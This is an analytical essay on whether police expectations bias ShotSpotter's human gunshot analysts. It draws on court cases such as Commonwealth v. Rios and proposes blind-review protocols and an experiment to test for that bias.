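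Showing that a reviewer has a low false-alarm rate also takes many test sounds. If a reviewer makes no mistakes on *n* non-gun sounds, the true false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Three hundred fireworks and backfires, all judged correctly, would be enough to show a rate below 1%. Showing a rate below one in 4,200, which the company's claim seems to require in Chicago, would take more than 12,000 sounds without a mistake. A city could not stage that many explosions, but a library of recordings with known sources could supply enough sounds, and a few hundred live sounds could show whether the results also apply on the street.

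## Whether review turns police expectations into seemingly independent evidence

Testing reviewers on sounds of known origin would show how often they are right, but not whether a forensic report gives a jury any information beyond what detectives already believed. The Innocence Project warns that unvetted technology can worsen cognitive bias while hiding it. Applied to gunshot review, this criticism holds in a given case only if five claims are all true.

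| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Where it can be true |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst learned the police account | Messages or call notes from before the analysis | Reassessments, searches for missed shots and forensic reports; ordinarily not real-time review |
| The sound left room for judgement | Different answers from analysts working separately on the same recording | Every decision, but mainly with faint or echoing sounds |
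| The account affected the result | A different answer from analysts who did not know the account | Wherever an analyst learned the account |
| The report presented the result as an independent measurement | The wording of the report and the testimony | Summaries and forensic reports |
| A prosecutor or jury treated the result as corroboration | Closing arguments and court rulings | Any case in which the report reaches court |

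Real-time review mostly avoids turning police expectations into seemingly independent evidence, because reviewers decide before police have an account to pass on. For the other decisions, the case files usually contain some evidence about what the analyst knew and how prosecutors used the result, but almost never the comparison needed to show that the police account changed the analyst's answer.

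### A relocation in Springfield

The May 2025 opinion of Massachusetts's highest court in *Commonwealth v. Lee Manuel Rios*, published on FindLaw, describes a Springfield murder case in which the reported location of the gunshots changed after police requested a forensic report. The system recorded five gunshots at 2:32 a.m. on 24 March 2015. The next morning a resident found Kenneth Lopez's body in an alley 200 to 300 yards from the reported location. Police asked the company for the forensic report on 27 March. Four days later Ronald Cayabyab, an employee, sent one that placed all five shots at the address where the body was found. He testified that he had recalibrated the data by hand to remove echoes. A jury convicted Rios of the murder in 2018.

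Cayabyab knew something of what police thought. *Brief of Amici Curiae the New England Innocence Project* (Natarajan and Nandagopalan, 2024), in which lawyers for two innocence organisations supported Rios's appeal, cites trial testimony that a detective told him the alert concerned a homicide and had the wrong location. The court wrote more cautiously that he "may have had undocumented discussions" with police before finishing the report. *When Technology Testifies* (Mazzone, 2025), a survey of ShotSpotter rulings, treats the discussions as something he admitted. However, police may not have been the first to doubt the location. Cayabyab testified that the comments in the automatic report already described the alert as possibly mislocated, though the court does not say who wrote them or when.

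The strength of the match as evidence depends heavily on whether the analyst also knew the address. If he did not, and the detective's remark only made him willing to move the shots somewhere else within 300 yards, a match would be strong evidence that the recordings pointed to the alley. A point chosen at random in that area has only about a 1 in 120 chance of falling within 25 metres of the body. If he did know the address, he could have kept rejecting pulses, in good faith, until the position fitted, and the match would be much weaker evidence. Natarajan and Nandagopalan acknowledge that police may not have told him.

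The recordings left room for judgement. Calhoun and colleagues describe multilateration as "repeatable and objective", which is true of the calculation once someone has chosen the pulses. Paul Greene, the company's forensic manager, acknowledged in a 2017 California case that the manual adjustments are subjective. He described two analysts whose location estimates differed by 43 metres, probably because one had deleted or shifted a time stamp. This shows inconsistency rather than bias, since nothing suggests police had told the two analysts different things.

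Natarajan and Nandagopalan also argue that the Springfield relocation shows how tiny timing differences can move a location a long way, but this is doubtful. Sound travels about 34 centimetres in a millisecond, so unless the sensors were badly placed, a move of 200 yards implies a large timing error at one or more of them. An outside expert should be able to check an error of that size easily. But Cayabyab's report did not mention the echoes he had removed, and the company refused to disclose the calculations. Robert Maher, the acoustics specialist, stated for the defence that the report was not enough to assess the calculations' accuracy.

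Nobody repeated the analysis without the detective's remark, so its effect is unknown. A changed answer alone is weak evidence of bias. Natarajan and Nandagopalan note that in the fingerprint experiment with confessions and alibis, examiners received half of the old prints without any such information, and contradicted themselves half as often on those as on the rest. If they would have contradicted themselves at that lower rate on the other prints anyway, about two thirds of all the contradictions had a cause other than the confessions and alibis.

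The new location was probably right. Police found a bullet a few feet from the body, of the same calibre as those in the body, and Rios had described the place in a secret recording. But the same court has been stricter about suggestions to eyewitnesses. In *Commonwealth v. Gaines* (2024), a detective told a witness that he had identified the wrong people, and the witness then picked Gaines from a set of photographs to which police had added his picture. The court upheld an order for a new trial. Cayabyab was also told that an earlier answer was wrong, although he may not have known which answer police preferred.

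### How a report describes the analyst's part

In SoundThinking's sample forensic report, "ShotSpotter detected and located" the incident, and a table lists the times at which "the system calculated the trigger was pulled". A careful reader can still see that a person was involved, because an analyst signs the report and a note under one of the maps describes post-processing as "manual". The sample has no place to record what police told the analyst or which pulses the analyst considered and rejected. Mazzone observes that these reports combine computer and human analysis without distinguishing between them. Some carry a disclaimer about human involvement, but it does not typically identify what the person changed.

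The sample's conclusion also makes the result sound more thoroughly checked than it was. The nine shots were "found to be within the 25m accuracy circle", which the report defines as a circle around the actual shooting location. In a real case, the analyst would not normally know that location. The analyst can show only that two estimates from much the same sensors agree, and they would agree even if both contained the same error.

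The company has encouraged people to treat its reports as strong evidence. ShotSpotter (2021) called its forensic evidence "100% reliable and based entirely on the facts and science." It also told Gizmodo that real-time alerts are not used as evidence at trial, and that it instead provides detailed reports based on hours of review.

Courts have nevertheless admitted the shorter summaries. In *Commonwealth v. Weeden* (2023), which Mazzone describes, Pennsylvania's highest court allowed prosecutors to use a summary report to establish the time, place and number of shots. A detective without ShotSpotter training explained the report and testified that company analysts may add updates to a summary based on information from responding officers. Weeden argued that this made the summary a human statement, and that he had a constitutional right to question the person who made it. The court treated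 the summary as machine-generated and ruled against him.

The detective's testimony therefore describes how a police account can enter a document that a court regards as a machine's output, but it does not show that any officer's information changed the summary in Weeden's case. Justice David Wecht agreed with the result but was uneasy about the vague disclaimer and about the fact that the summary was created six months after the shooting. An analyst working that long afterwards could have known far more about the case than a real-time reviewer.

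### How jurors can give a report too much weight

Evidence corroborates a claim to the extent that it would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. The table uses invented figures to compare an analyst who knows nothing about the case with one who has heard from police that there was a gunshot.

| | Analyst not told | Analyst told to expect a gunshot |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a gunshot when there was one | 90% | 95% |
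| Reports a gunshot when there was none | 10% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of the report | 9 | 1.9 |
| Probability of a gunshot after the report, starting from even odds | 90% | 66% |
| The same, starting from odds of 3 to 1 | 96% | 85% |

The informed analyst misses fewer gunshots but reports a gunshot in half the cases where there was none. Both analysts may write the same sentence, and jurors who don't know about the phone call will give both reports the same weight. If these jurors start from even odds, they will be 90% sure there was a gunshot when the informed analyst's report justifies only 66%.

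In the last row, the jurors have also heard the detective's reasons for believing there was a shot, and those reasons alone justify odds of 3 to 1. Jurors who mistake the informed analyst for an uninformed one will think there is a 4% chance that no gun was fired, when the true figure is 15%. They have counted the detective's reasons twice, once directly and once through the analyst.

Prosecutors use the system's records as corroboration, and SoundThinking's *Forensic Services Success Story* (2023) offers them for "corroboration or discrediting of other evidence". In the Rios trial, prosecutors argued that ShotSpotter supported witnesses who were testifying under cooperation agreements. This was fair for the time and number of shots, because the software had logged five shots at 2:32 a.m. on the night of the murder, more than a day before police knew that anyone was dead. No detective's theory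 could have influenced either figure. The location, however, came from someone who had heard from police.

The number of shots can matter as much as whether a shot was fired. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), another case in Mazzone's survey, California officers had heard six "and possibly seven" shots but could not identify the gun. Prosecutors used a ShotSpotter recording of seven distinct sounds to prove that it was semi-automatic, presumably because many revolvers hold only six rounds. An appeal court reversed that conviction because the trial court had admitted the recording without evidence that the system was reliable. There is no sign that police influenced the recording or an analyst in that case, but the charge depended on one additional sound, and an analyst's independence matters most for findings like that.

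### Bias cascades and bias snowballs

*The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways in which bias can spread through an investigation. In a bias cascade, irrelevant information passes from one stage of the work to a later one, as when someone collects evidence at a crime scene and then analyses it in the laboratory, still knowing what they learned at the scene. In a bias snowball, several sources of evidence influence one another, so the bias grows. For example, a bite-mark examiner who knows that DNA from the bite matched the suspect may be more likely to see a match in the teeth. The DNA evidence then reaches the jury twice, once directly and once through the bite-mark examiner's conclusion.

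A police request to look for more shots would count as a bias cascade if it affected the analyst's count. It would become a bias snowball if the new count then changed other evidence. For example, an officer might remember hearing four shots, learn that ShotSpotter found five, and testify to five. A prosecutor could then present the officer and the report as two sources that agree, even though both counts depend on the same doubtful sound.

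Something similar has happened with facial recognition. Natarajan and Nandagopalan describe wrongful arrests in which software picked out an innocent person who resembled the suspect. Police then showed an eyewitness that person's photograph, and the eyewitness chose it because of the same resemblance. The identification seemed to confirm the software's match, although it depended on that match.

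The order of events in Springfield makes a snowball unlikely. On 29 March, one of Rios's associates secretly recorded him counting the houses to show where the shooting had happened. Cayabyab did not send his report until 31 March, and police obtained the recording the same day. The report could not have influenced what Rios said, and the recording almost certainly did not influence the report. (The defence argued that someone had edited the recordings, which is a separate question.) Dates like these can be better evidence of independence than an analyst's assurance that he was not influenced.

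Having a second analyst check the first does not help if both have read the same request. Jurors might treat two reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, as having a combined ratio of 81. But if the second analyst would always agree with the first, the two reports together are worth no more than one, which is 1.9 in the example. In the Madrid bombing case, several FBI examiners and an independent examiner all wrongly matched the same fingerprint to Mayfield. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's prints, and that the FBI's verification procedures had probably contributed to the bias.

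### Whether police feedback trains the software

Police expectations could in theory affect more than a single case. If a complaint from police changes a sound's label and the software is then trained on that label, its later output could reflect officers' assumptions and so appear to confirm them.

Part of this loop is documented. Calhoun and colleagues, all company employees, wrote in 2021 that the company trained the classifier on field recordings labelled by human reviewers. Ground truth was unavailable in the vast majority of cases, and they expected some labels to be wrong. SoundThinking (2026) still presents fifteen years of "human augmented" recordings as an advantage over competitors.

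The link from police complaints to training labels is an inference. Calhoun and colleagues mention only the reviewers' labels and do not say whether the company updates them after a complaint. Even if it does, the direct effect is probably small. The 27 reclassification notices that Max obtained were sent by Chicago over one year. During eleven months of the following year, reviewers affirmed more than 43,000 sounds in the city as gunfire. Corrections on that scale would change fewer than one in a thousand gunfire labels, although they might matter more if they were concentrated among unusual sounds.

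Police may influence the training data more by not disputing alerts than by disputing them. According to the University of Michigan (2022), the company counts an alert as false only if police show that something else made the sound. If the company also keeps the original training label until police show this, a firework that a reviewer mistook for a gunshot will usually stay in the training data as a gunshot, even if police had no expectations about the sound.

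A wrong label does limited damage if, as the company says, the software only filters out obvious non-gunshots. But if reviewers regularly dismissed one kind of gunshot as a firework, the software could learn to discard those shots before anyone heard them. As one protection against this, the system combines the outputs of two classifiers in a way intended to reduce missed gunshots, according to Calhoun and colleagues.

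An earlier label could also affect how the software classifies the next bang on the same street, even without retraining, because the classifier receives the locations of recent nearby incidents and counts of recent activity along with the sound itself. The direction of this effect is unclear, since a run of recent bangs could suggest either a gunfight or a firework display.

A similar loop could affect the reviewers. SoundThinking says in *The ACLU Was Wrong About ShotSpotter® Technology* that it holds each reviewer to 99.9% monthly accuracy. Most sounds have no ground truth, so the company must be scoring reviewers at least partly against something else. If it uses police complaints, which are mostly about missed gunshots, reviewers will learn that accepting a doubtful sound is safer than dismissing it. Their decisions could then reflect what police generally want, even if they know nothing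 about the particular case. The company could settle the matter by publishing how it calculates the score and recording which training labels it changed after hearing from police.

### Replaying the audio, checking the log and questioning the analyst

ShotSpotter's recordings survive, so anyone who doubts an analyst can listen to them. This is a good defense against an accusation of fabrication but only a partial one against an accusation of bias, because keeping a recording does not in itself test for bias. The sensors record 48,000 samples a second but discard this version after processing it. For 30 hours they keep a copy with 12,000 samples a second, which cannot contain frequencies above 6,000 hertz, and staff save short clips from it for forensic work. A clip may be enough for a second analyst who has heard nothing from police to repeat the count, which would test for bias.

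Jurors who hear the clip in court, like those in the Simmons trials, already know what each side wants them to hear. Massachusetts's highest court recognised this problem with video in *Commonwealth v. Wardsworth* (2019), which Natarajan and Nandagopalan cite. Police officers had told jurors that the defendant was the person in poor-quality footage, and the court held that this improperly primed the jurors before they had seen it. An expert who announces five gunshots before playing a faint recording may prime jurors in the same way, and those who then hear five may believe they have checked the expert's work for themselves.

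The company also logs changes, which made it possible to trace what happened in Rochester, but a log may leave out the reasons for them. In Springfield, the defence had both the old and new locations but still could not determine which echoes Cayabyab had removed or everything police had said to him.

Cross-examination can fill some of these gaps. Rios's lawyer got Cayabyab to agree that he had "manually selected some of the data" and reprocessed it by a method he would not disclose. The court thought her questioning was so effective that a defence expert would have added little. It also said that a judge should allow a hearing on the reliability of this kind of forensic work if a defendant asks for one, but Rios had not asked.

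Questioning an analyst is less useful for finding out whether police influenced them, because the analyst can sincerely deny it and be wrong. The defence may also lack the records it needs to test the analyst's skill. In an Illinois case, *People v. Jones* (2023), the company refused to comply with a court order to produce records of an analyst's qualifications and training. At Weeden's trial, no analyst was in court to be questioned.

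One objection is that analysts sometimes contradict police. Greene has testified that the company refused some requests to change a label, and in Chicago it told prosecutors that its evidence did not support their theory. These examples count against the idea that analysts just write down what police want, but they are little evidence against a weaker influence. Suppose police ask about 1,000 sounds they believe are gunshots, and 900 of them are. The informed analyst in the example above would contradict police 95 times, by missing 45 real gunshots and correctly rejecting 50 other sounds, while an uninformed analyst would contradict them 180 times. The company could truthfully say that its informed analysts disagree with police in nearly one request in ten, but a report that agreed with police would still have a likelihood ratio of only 1.9.

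A single report that contradicts the police account is more informative than one that agrees with it. When the informed analyst reports that a sound was not a gunshot, that report favours "no gunshot" by 10 to 1, because the analyst reached that conclusion despite the police account. Defence lawyers therefore have good reason to ask for every analysis the company did in a case, including any that prosecutors chose not to use.

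### What jurors make of evidence that sounds scientific

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that admitting a method's limits may not reduce its influence much. Natarajan and Nandagopalan summarise a 2009 study by McQuiston-Surrett and Saks in which an expert compared hair from a crime scene with the defendant's. Participants were more likely to believe that the hair was the defendant's, and to infer guilt, if the expert called it a "match" or "similar in all microscopic characteristics". This remained true when the expert conceded under cross-examination that the method had undergone little scientific testing and that the conclusion was subjective. In a 2020 study by Garrett and colleagues, mock jurors also gave significant weight to a firearms examiner's declaration of a match.

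Natarajan and Nandagopalan were arguing for a new trial, so they had reason to choose studies that favoured their case. Real juries also do not always defer to experts. The first Rochester jury heard Greene identify five gunshots and still acquitted Simmons of attempted murder.

Both studies support the concern that jurors give too much weight to forensic testimony, but because they involved opinions from human experts, they cannot show whether jurors give such testimony more weight when it appears to come from a machine. Jurors might trust a machine because it has no stake in the case, or distrust it because nobody can explain how it works. To find out, researchers could give mock jurors the same recording and count of five, changing only the description. One group would read that ShotSpotter detected five gunshots, a second that an analyst counted five, and a third that the analyst counted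 five after police asked the analyst to look for more. A difference in the weight the first two groups gave the count would show the effect of apparent objectivity. If the third group gave the count no less weight than the second, telling jurors about the police request would not be enough to correct for its influence on the analyst.

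## How analysts could be shielded from police expectations

A police request for more shots may change what an analyst hears before jurors ever learn of it. Forensic laboratories can act earlier by controlling what examiners know while they work. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) compares three ways of doing this. A laboratory can appoint a case manager, who knows the whole case and gives examiners only the information their task requires. It can withhold biasing information until examiners have made their key judgements, which is called sequential unmasking. Or it can have one examiner who knows about the case make the key judgements, then ask a second who knows nothing about it to repeat them. A company that reviews gunshot recordings could combine all three.

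### Linear sequential unmasking and its expanded form

Dan Krane and colleagues proposed the method for DNA laboratories in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008). An analyst who already knows a suspect's DNA profile may read an unclear crime-scene sample in a way that fits the profile, so Krane's group wanted analysts to interpret the sample first. Analysts could still revise their first reading as often as they liked, provided they documented each change.

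Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, considered this too permissive, because documenting a biased change makes it visible but does not prevent it. Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), also has examiners state how confident they are in their first analysis, for example by marking each part green, yellow or red. Examiners can revise a doubtful judgement fairly easily, but changing a confident one may require a colleague's blind review, or the laboratory may forbid it. Dror and colleagues also suggest letting examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. That rule would be a mistake for gunshot audio, because police usually hope for an extra shot and examiners would still be free to add one.

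LSU was designed for comparing evidence with a reference sample, such as a suspect's fingerprint. A gunshot analyst has no such sample, but a police shot count can bias the analysis in much the same way. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded form, LSU-E, for use in any forensic discipline. It ranks information by biasing power (how strongly it could push an examiner towards a particular conclusion), objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who interprets it) and relevance (how essential it is to the task). Examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turned these criteria into a worksheet.

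The person filling in the worksheet names each piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and notes how to limit any bias. Low ratings are better, so the scales measure subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance. The table applies the worksheet to a gunshot request. The ratings for sensors, walls and calibre are illustrative, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest the others for similar information in other disciplines.

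| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | What the case manager does with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recordings | 1 | 3 | 1 | Provides them at the start |
| Failed sensors and air temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 | Provides them at the start |
| A large wall near the scene | 2 | 2 | 2 | Releases it after the first count |
| Calibre | 4 | 1 | 3 | Releases it after the wall, if the analyst needs it |
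| Another analyst's result | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withholds it, then compares the two |
| The answer police expect | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withholds it during the count |
| A suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | Withholds it |
| "The case depends on this recording" | 5 | 1 | 5 | Withholds it |

Adding up the three ratings would be misleading. The last item in the table totals 11, as does a fingerprint database's ranking of possible matches (4, 4 and 3). Quigley-McBride and colleagues would let an examiner see the ranking after a first analysis, but no analyst ever needs to know the table's last item, that a case depends on the result. It would be better to use relevance to decide whether an analyst should receive a piece of information, and biasing power to decide when.

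People may also prefer to examine the same information in different orders. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists in what order they would examine a child's recorded interview, its transcript and a suspect's statement. About 37% would read the transcript and then watch the recording, 31% preferred the reverse, and both groups left the suspect's statement until last. Some wanted to start with the recording because they considered it the most accurate evidence, while others feared that the child's emotions would sway them. A gunshot company should fix one order in advance for all requests, so that nobody chooses it with a particular case in mind.

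### A protocol for a gunshot request

Suppose police call at 1 a.m. to say that an officer returned fire outside a particular house at 9:08 p.m. The system recorded four shots, but police believe there were five and want someone to listen for the fifth. The company could handle the request in seven steps.

1. The case manager saves the audio from every sensor in the area before the system overwrites it.
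2. The case manager gives the analyst a time window and an area, such as 8:45 to 9:15 p.m. and twelve blocks, with the air temperature and a list of failed sensors. The reported time should fall at a random point in the window, because an analyst would soon learn to look in the middle.
3. The analyst lists every impulsive sound, labels it as a gunshot, something else or unclear, and states how confident the label is. The analyst then counts the shots and locates each sound, noting which pulses the calculation used and which it left out.
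4. The analyst locks these answers. The software records the time and saves any later change as a new entry.
5. The case manager releases further information one piece at a time, in the fixed order. After each piece, the analyst records what changed and why. If the analyst wants to reverse a confident judgement, a colleague reviews that sound without knowing the reason.
6. A second analyst repeats steps 3 and 4 without knowing the first result or who produced it.
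7. The case manager compares both results with the original alert, the police count and the position of any casings. If a court wants rival counts compared, the analysts receive them now. The report includes the locked answers as well as the final ones.

Suppose the analyst finds 12 impulsive sounds, labels four of them gunshots and marks one, a faint bang two seconds before the shots, as unclear. Learning about a nearby wall would not explain the bang, because an echo cannot arrive before the shot that caused it. If nothing else in the released information helps identify the bang, the report should describe four gunshots and one unclear sound. The other seven sounds can be used to estimate how often similar noises occur on that street. Silvon Simmons's lawyers in Rochester had too little audio to make such an estimate.

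Listening to half an hour of street sound could intrude on people's privacy. Software could limit this by extracting only a second or two around each sudden noise, so the analyst would hear very little conversation. The threshold for a sudden noise would have to be low enough to include faint shots, and the company should set it before anyone asks about a case.

### Requests in which nobody expects a gunshot

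Even under this protocol, the analyst knows that someone requested a search and can infer that a shooting probably occurred. Dummy requests would make that inference less reliable. The case manager would send the analyst audio from times and places where nobody had reported gunfire, in the same format as a real request. If 90% of real requests concern actual gunfire and a quarter of all requests are dummies, the chance that a request concerns actual gunfire falls to about 68%.

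Dummy requests also measure how often analysts identify gunshots that didn't happen. If an analyst identifies a gunshot in three of 100 dummy windows, the false-positive rate is probably around 3%, although one of the three could be a real shot that nobody reported. The case manager should therefore include some recordings of sounds whose source is known.

A case manager could also hide the disputed audio window among four others from the same street. An analyst guessing at random would pick the disputed one only 20% of the time, so finding a shot only there would be better evidence than finding one in a window presented alone. Fingerprint researchers have tested similar line-ups of prints. Quigley-McBride and colleagues lower their rating of the biasing power of a suspect's print from 4 to 2 when examiners see it in a line-up, because line-ups make examiners more cautious. That caution may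 also make them miss more true matches.

The Houston Forensic Science Center already mixes blind test cases into ordinary work in six disciplines, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*. Its case managers act as intermediaries between analysts and the people who request tests, so the laboratory can submit a test case without the analyst noticing. The laboratory spent a lot on supplies to start the programme, but *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that, outside toxicology, preparing samples costs little each year compared with buying conventional tests. A gunshot company would need only audio files, so its main expense would be analysts' time.

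### Whether the remedies work

The most direct test of sequencing, *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), found no benefit. In this preregistered study, 308 people, most of them with no experience of risk assessment, judged how likely a fictitious rapist was to reoffend. They filled in a standard risk scale based on the man's age and criminal record, and learned that the correct score indicated a below-average risk. They then decided whether their own assessment would match the score. Some also read irrelevant details that made him seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

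Among people who never saw these details, 48% departed from the score, almost always upwards. The figure was 76% for those who read the details before using the scale and 72% for those who read them afterwards. Withholding the details therefore reduced departures much more than delaying them did. The four-point reduction from delaying them has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to 16 percentage points, so delay could have removed about half of the 28-point effect or none of it. The average departure was slightly larger when people read the details afterwards than when they read them first, which makes a substantial benefit from delay less likely.

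The result makes sense because participants already had their scores when they learned the irrelevant details, so the details affected only what they did with those scores. Of the 70 people in the sequenced group who raised their assessment, 53 cited the irrelevant details as a reason. A gunshot analyst could similarly record a count of four, hear that police expect five, and change the count for a reason they sincerely believe.

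Having analysts lock in a judgement of the sound before they see the police account can protect that first judgement, but only withholding the account protects the final one. Suppose an analyst thinks a faint sound is twice as likely to occur with a gunshot as without one, and the police account puts the odds of a shot at 9 to 1. The combined odds are 18 to 1 whichever the analyst considers first, so an analyst who reports a gunshot on those odds has used the police account despite following the correct order. The locked judgement is still useful because it preserves the likelihood ratio of 2, but a court benefits only if the report includes it.

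Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride criticised the experiment because LSU-E calls for keeping irrelevant information out of the analysis altogether. They also objected that real assessors do not learn the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that forensic psychologists have little guidance on what is relevant and often have to read the whole file. Gunshot analysis is closer to fingerprint work, because an analyst can count shots without most of the police file. Oberlader and Verschuere also accept that they tested only sequencing, and not other parts of LSU-E such as documenting changes. The experiment is therefore a good argument for excluding the police count, but a weaker one against LSU-E as a whole.

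Evidence for blind checking is more encouraging. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If informed examiners disagreed 2% of the time, blind ones would disagree about 9% of the time. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status, so a second gunshot analyst should not know whose work they are repeating. The right answer is usually unknown in casework, so the increase in disagreement shows that blind second opinions are more independent, but not whether they are more accurate.

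In Houston, eight of 40 blind checks of firearms examinations (20%, 95% confidence interval 9% to 36%) led to a consultation because the examiners had reached different conclusions. In each case, the two examiners discussed their reasons until they agreed, without needing a third examiner. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the more senior or confident person prevail. A gunshot report should therefore give both analysts' original counts, even if they later agree on one.

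Other laboratories have shown that the methods are practical, but not how many errors they prevent. Costa Rica's state forensic laboratory has used LSU and blind tests in its questioned documents section, according to the US Department of Justice's *Costa Rica*. *Biased and Biasing* notes that after the Madrid fingerprint error, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on analysing the crime-scene print first. However, Pena and colleagues found that withholding case information made no difference to how examiners compared fingerprints and shoe prints. If gunshot analysts can resist ordinary police accounts equally well, shielding them will change few results. The study also gives no sign that shielding would make their work worse.

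### Urgency, small teams and context that analysts need

Sometimes police need an answer quickly, for instance when they are looking for someone who may be bleeding. Saving the audio preserves the evidence for later analysis but does not remove the immediate danger. An employee who knows everything police know could search the recordings at once and tell officers what might be there. Officers would treat the answer as a lead, and a different analyst, who had not been given the police account, would analyse the recordings for court. *Biased and Biasing* calls this kind of separation compartmentalisation.

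A small company without enough people to keep the roles permanently separate could have the same employee manage one case and analyse another, as long as nobody did both jobs in the same case. If that is impossible, the company could let the first analyst know the context and send only the disputed judgement to a second analyst who doesn't know it. An outside acoustician could be the second analyst if the company shared the raw audio and its method of calculation.

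The extra cost is modest compared with what is at stake in a murder trial. If a second analyst spent four hours on a case, the time would cost $1,400 even at the $350 an hour that SoundThinking charges for expert testimony. The company could use the full protocol only for reports that may reach court and for changes to a label, count or location requested by police.

Michael Freeman and Ellen Strömmer raise a more serious objection in *Letter to the Editor re* (2021). The pathologist who performed George Floyd's autopsy chose not to watch the video of his arrest beforehand, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are essential to an autopsy and that nobody should hide them. They are right about autopsies, because pathologists have to determine how a person died, and restraint may leave few physical signs. Gunshot analysts have a narrower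 task, and the protocol gives them the facts they need without a shot count or a suspect's confession.

Freeman and Strömmer also suggest changing the identities of the people involved and asking whether the conclusion would stay the same. An analyst who has added a fifth shot could ask whether the same bump would have counted as a shot if police had expected four. The answer would not be reliable, since people are poor judges of their own biases, but asking could lead the analyst to send a doubtful sound for blind review.

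Some examiners will resist such measures. Fewer than half of those surveyed for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* supported blind testing. But the measures may help examiners more than they expect. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures to reduce bias. Dror says that if laboratories recorded every communication with police, officers would be less inclined to pass on irrelevant details.

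### What forensic standards require

In the United States, the clearest official statements on shielding examiners are recommendations. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences called for blind proficiency testing, which *Blind testing in firearms* describes as a more precise test of a worker's accuracy. The National Commission on Forensic Science issued its statement on task-relevant information in 2015, but it could not require laboratories to follow it.

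Laboratories accredited under the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, must identify risks to their impartiality and show how they eliminate or minimise them. The standard does not prescribe LSU or any other method. Accredited forensic laboratories must also take proficiency tests, but in most of these the analysts know they are being tested, which may make them more careful than usual. A laboratory can therefore pass its required tests without finding out how its analysts respond to a detective's theory.

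SoundThinking's request form and sample forensic report differ from the protocol described here, but the company may have internal safeguards that do not appear in either document. If so, it could publish them, along with the number of locked answers that analysts later changed.

### An experiment with true, false and absent police accounts

An experiment could show whether police accounts change gunshot analysts' answers and whether the protocol helps. It could follow the design of *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, in which researchers attached criminal histories to photographs at random. Participants more often picked out the person whose supposed history included similar crimes, even though the randomly assigned histories could not have been a genuine clue.

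For gunshots, an independent team could start with the recordings of known origin from the test of software with and without reviewers. It would then choose or stage incidents with four clear gunshots and one doubtful sound. The doubtful sound would be a real fifth shot in half of the incidents and an echo, a firecracker or a slammed door in the rest.

Trained forensic analysts would receive each recording with a true police account, a false one or none. Each recording would contain four or five shots, and the false account would give the wrong one of those two numbers. Each analyst would hear a recording only once, but the team would rotate the accounts among analysts so that every recording appeared equally often under all three conditions. The analysts would agree to take part months in advance, and the recordings would arrive among their normal work. A case manager would keep the test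 recordings out of real investigations.

The team would also test the remedy by randomly assigning analysts to two equal groups. One group would read the account before listening. The other would listen and lock in an answer, then read the account and give a final answer. Both groups would follow the same rules for labelling sounds and explaining changes, so that only the timing of the account differed.

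Suppose analysts in the experiment accept 20% of the false fifth sounds without an account and 35% when police expect five shots. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 140 judgements in each condition. Twenty analysts could provide these by each judging seven such sounds per condition, but the team should aim for more analysts because one person's answers tend to be similar. Testing the locked answers as well would roughly double the number of analysts needed.

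The important measure is how often analysts count the doubtful sound as a shot, both when it was one and when it was not. Expecting five shots could raise both rates, which might make a reported fifth shot weaker evidence. The table lists the main possible results.

| Result for the doubtful sounds | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The account makes no difference, and the trial was large enough to detect a modest one | The view that trained analysts can resist police expectations, so shielding them matters less |
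| Expecting five shots makes analysts accept more real shots and more other sounds | The view that reports partly repeat what police already believed |
| True accounts improve accuracy and false accounts do no harm | Letting analysts use police accounts |
| Locked answers are accurate, but final answers follow the account | Withholding the account, or giving the court the locked answer |
| Final answers shift less when analysts lock an answer first | Sequencing as a remedy in its own right |

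The team should report results for true and false police accounts separately. Half of the accounts in the experiment would be false, but most police accounts in real cases may be true, so a single accuracy figure could make context look more harmful than it usually is. The team should also separate the results for clear and faint recordings. If police accounts changed answers only for faint recordings, the company could use the full protocol for those and a simpler check for the rest, as long as someone who had not seen the police account decided which recordings were faint.
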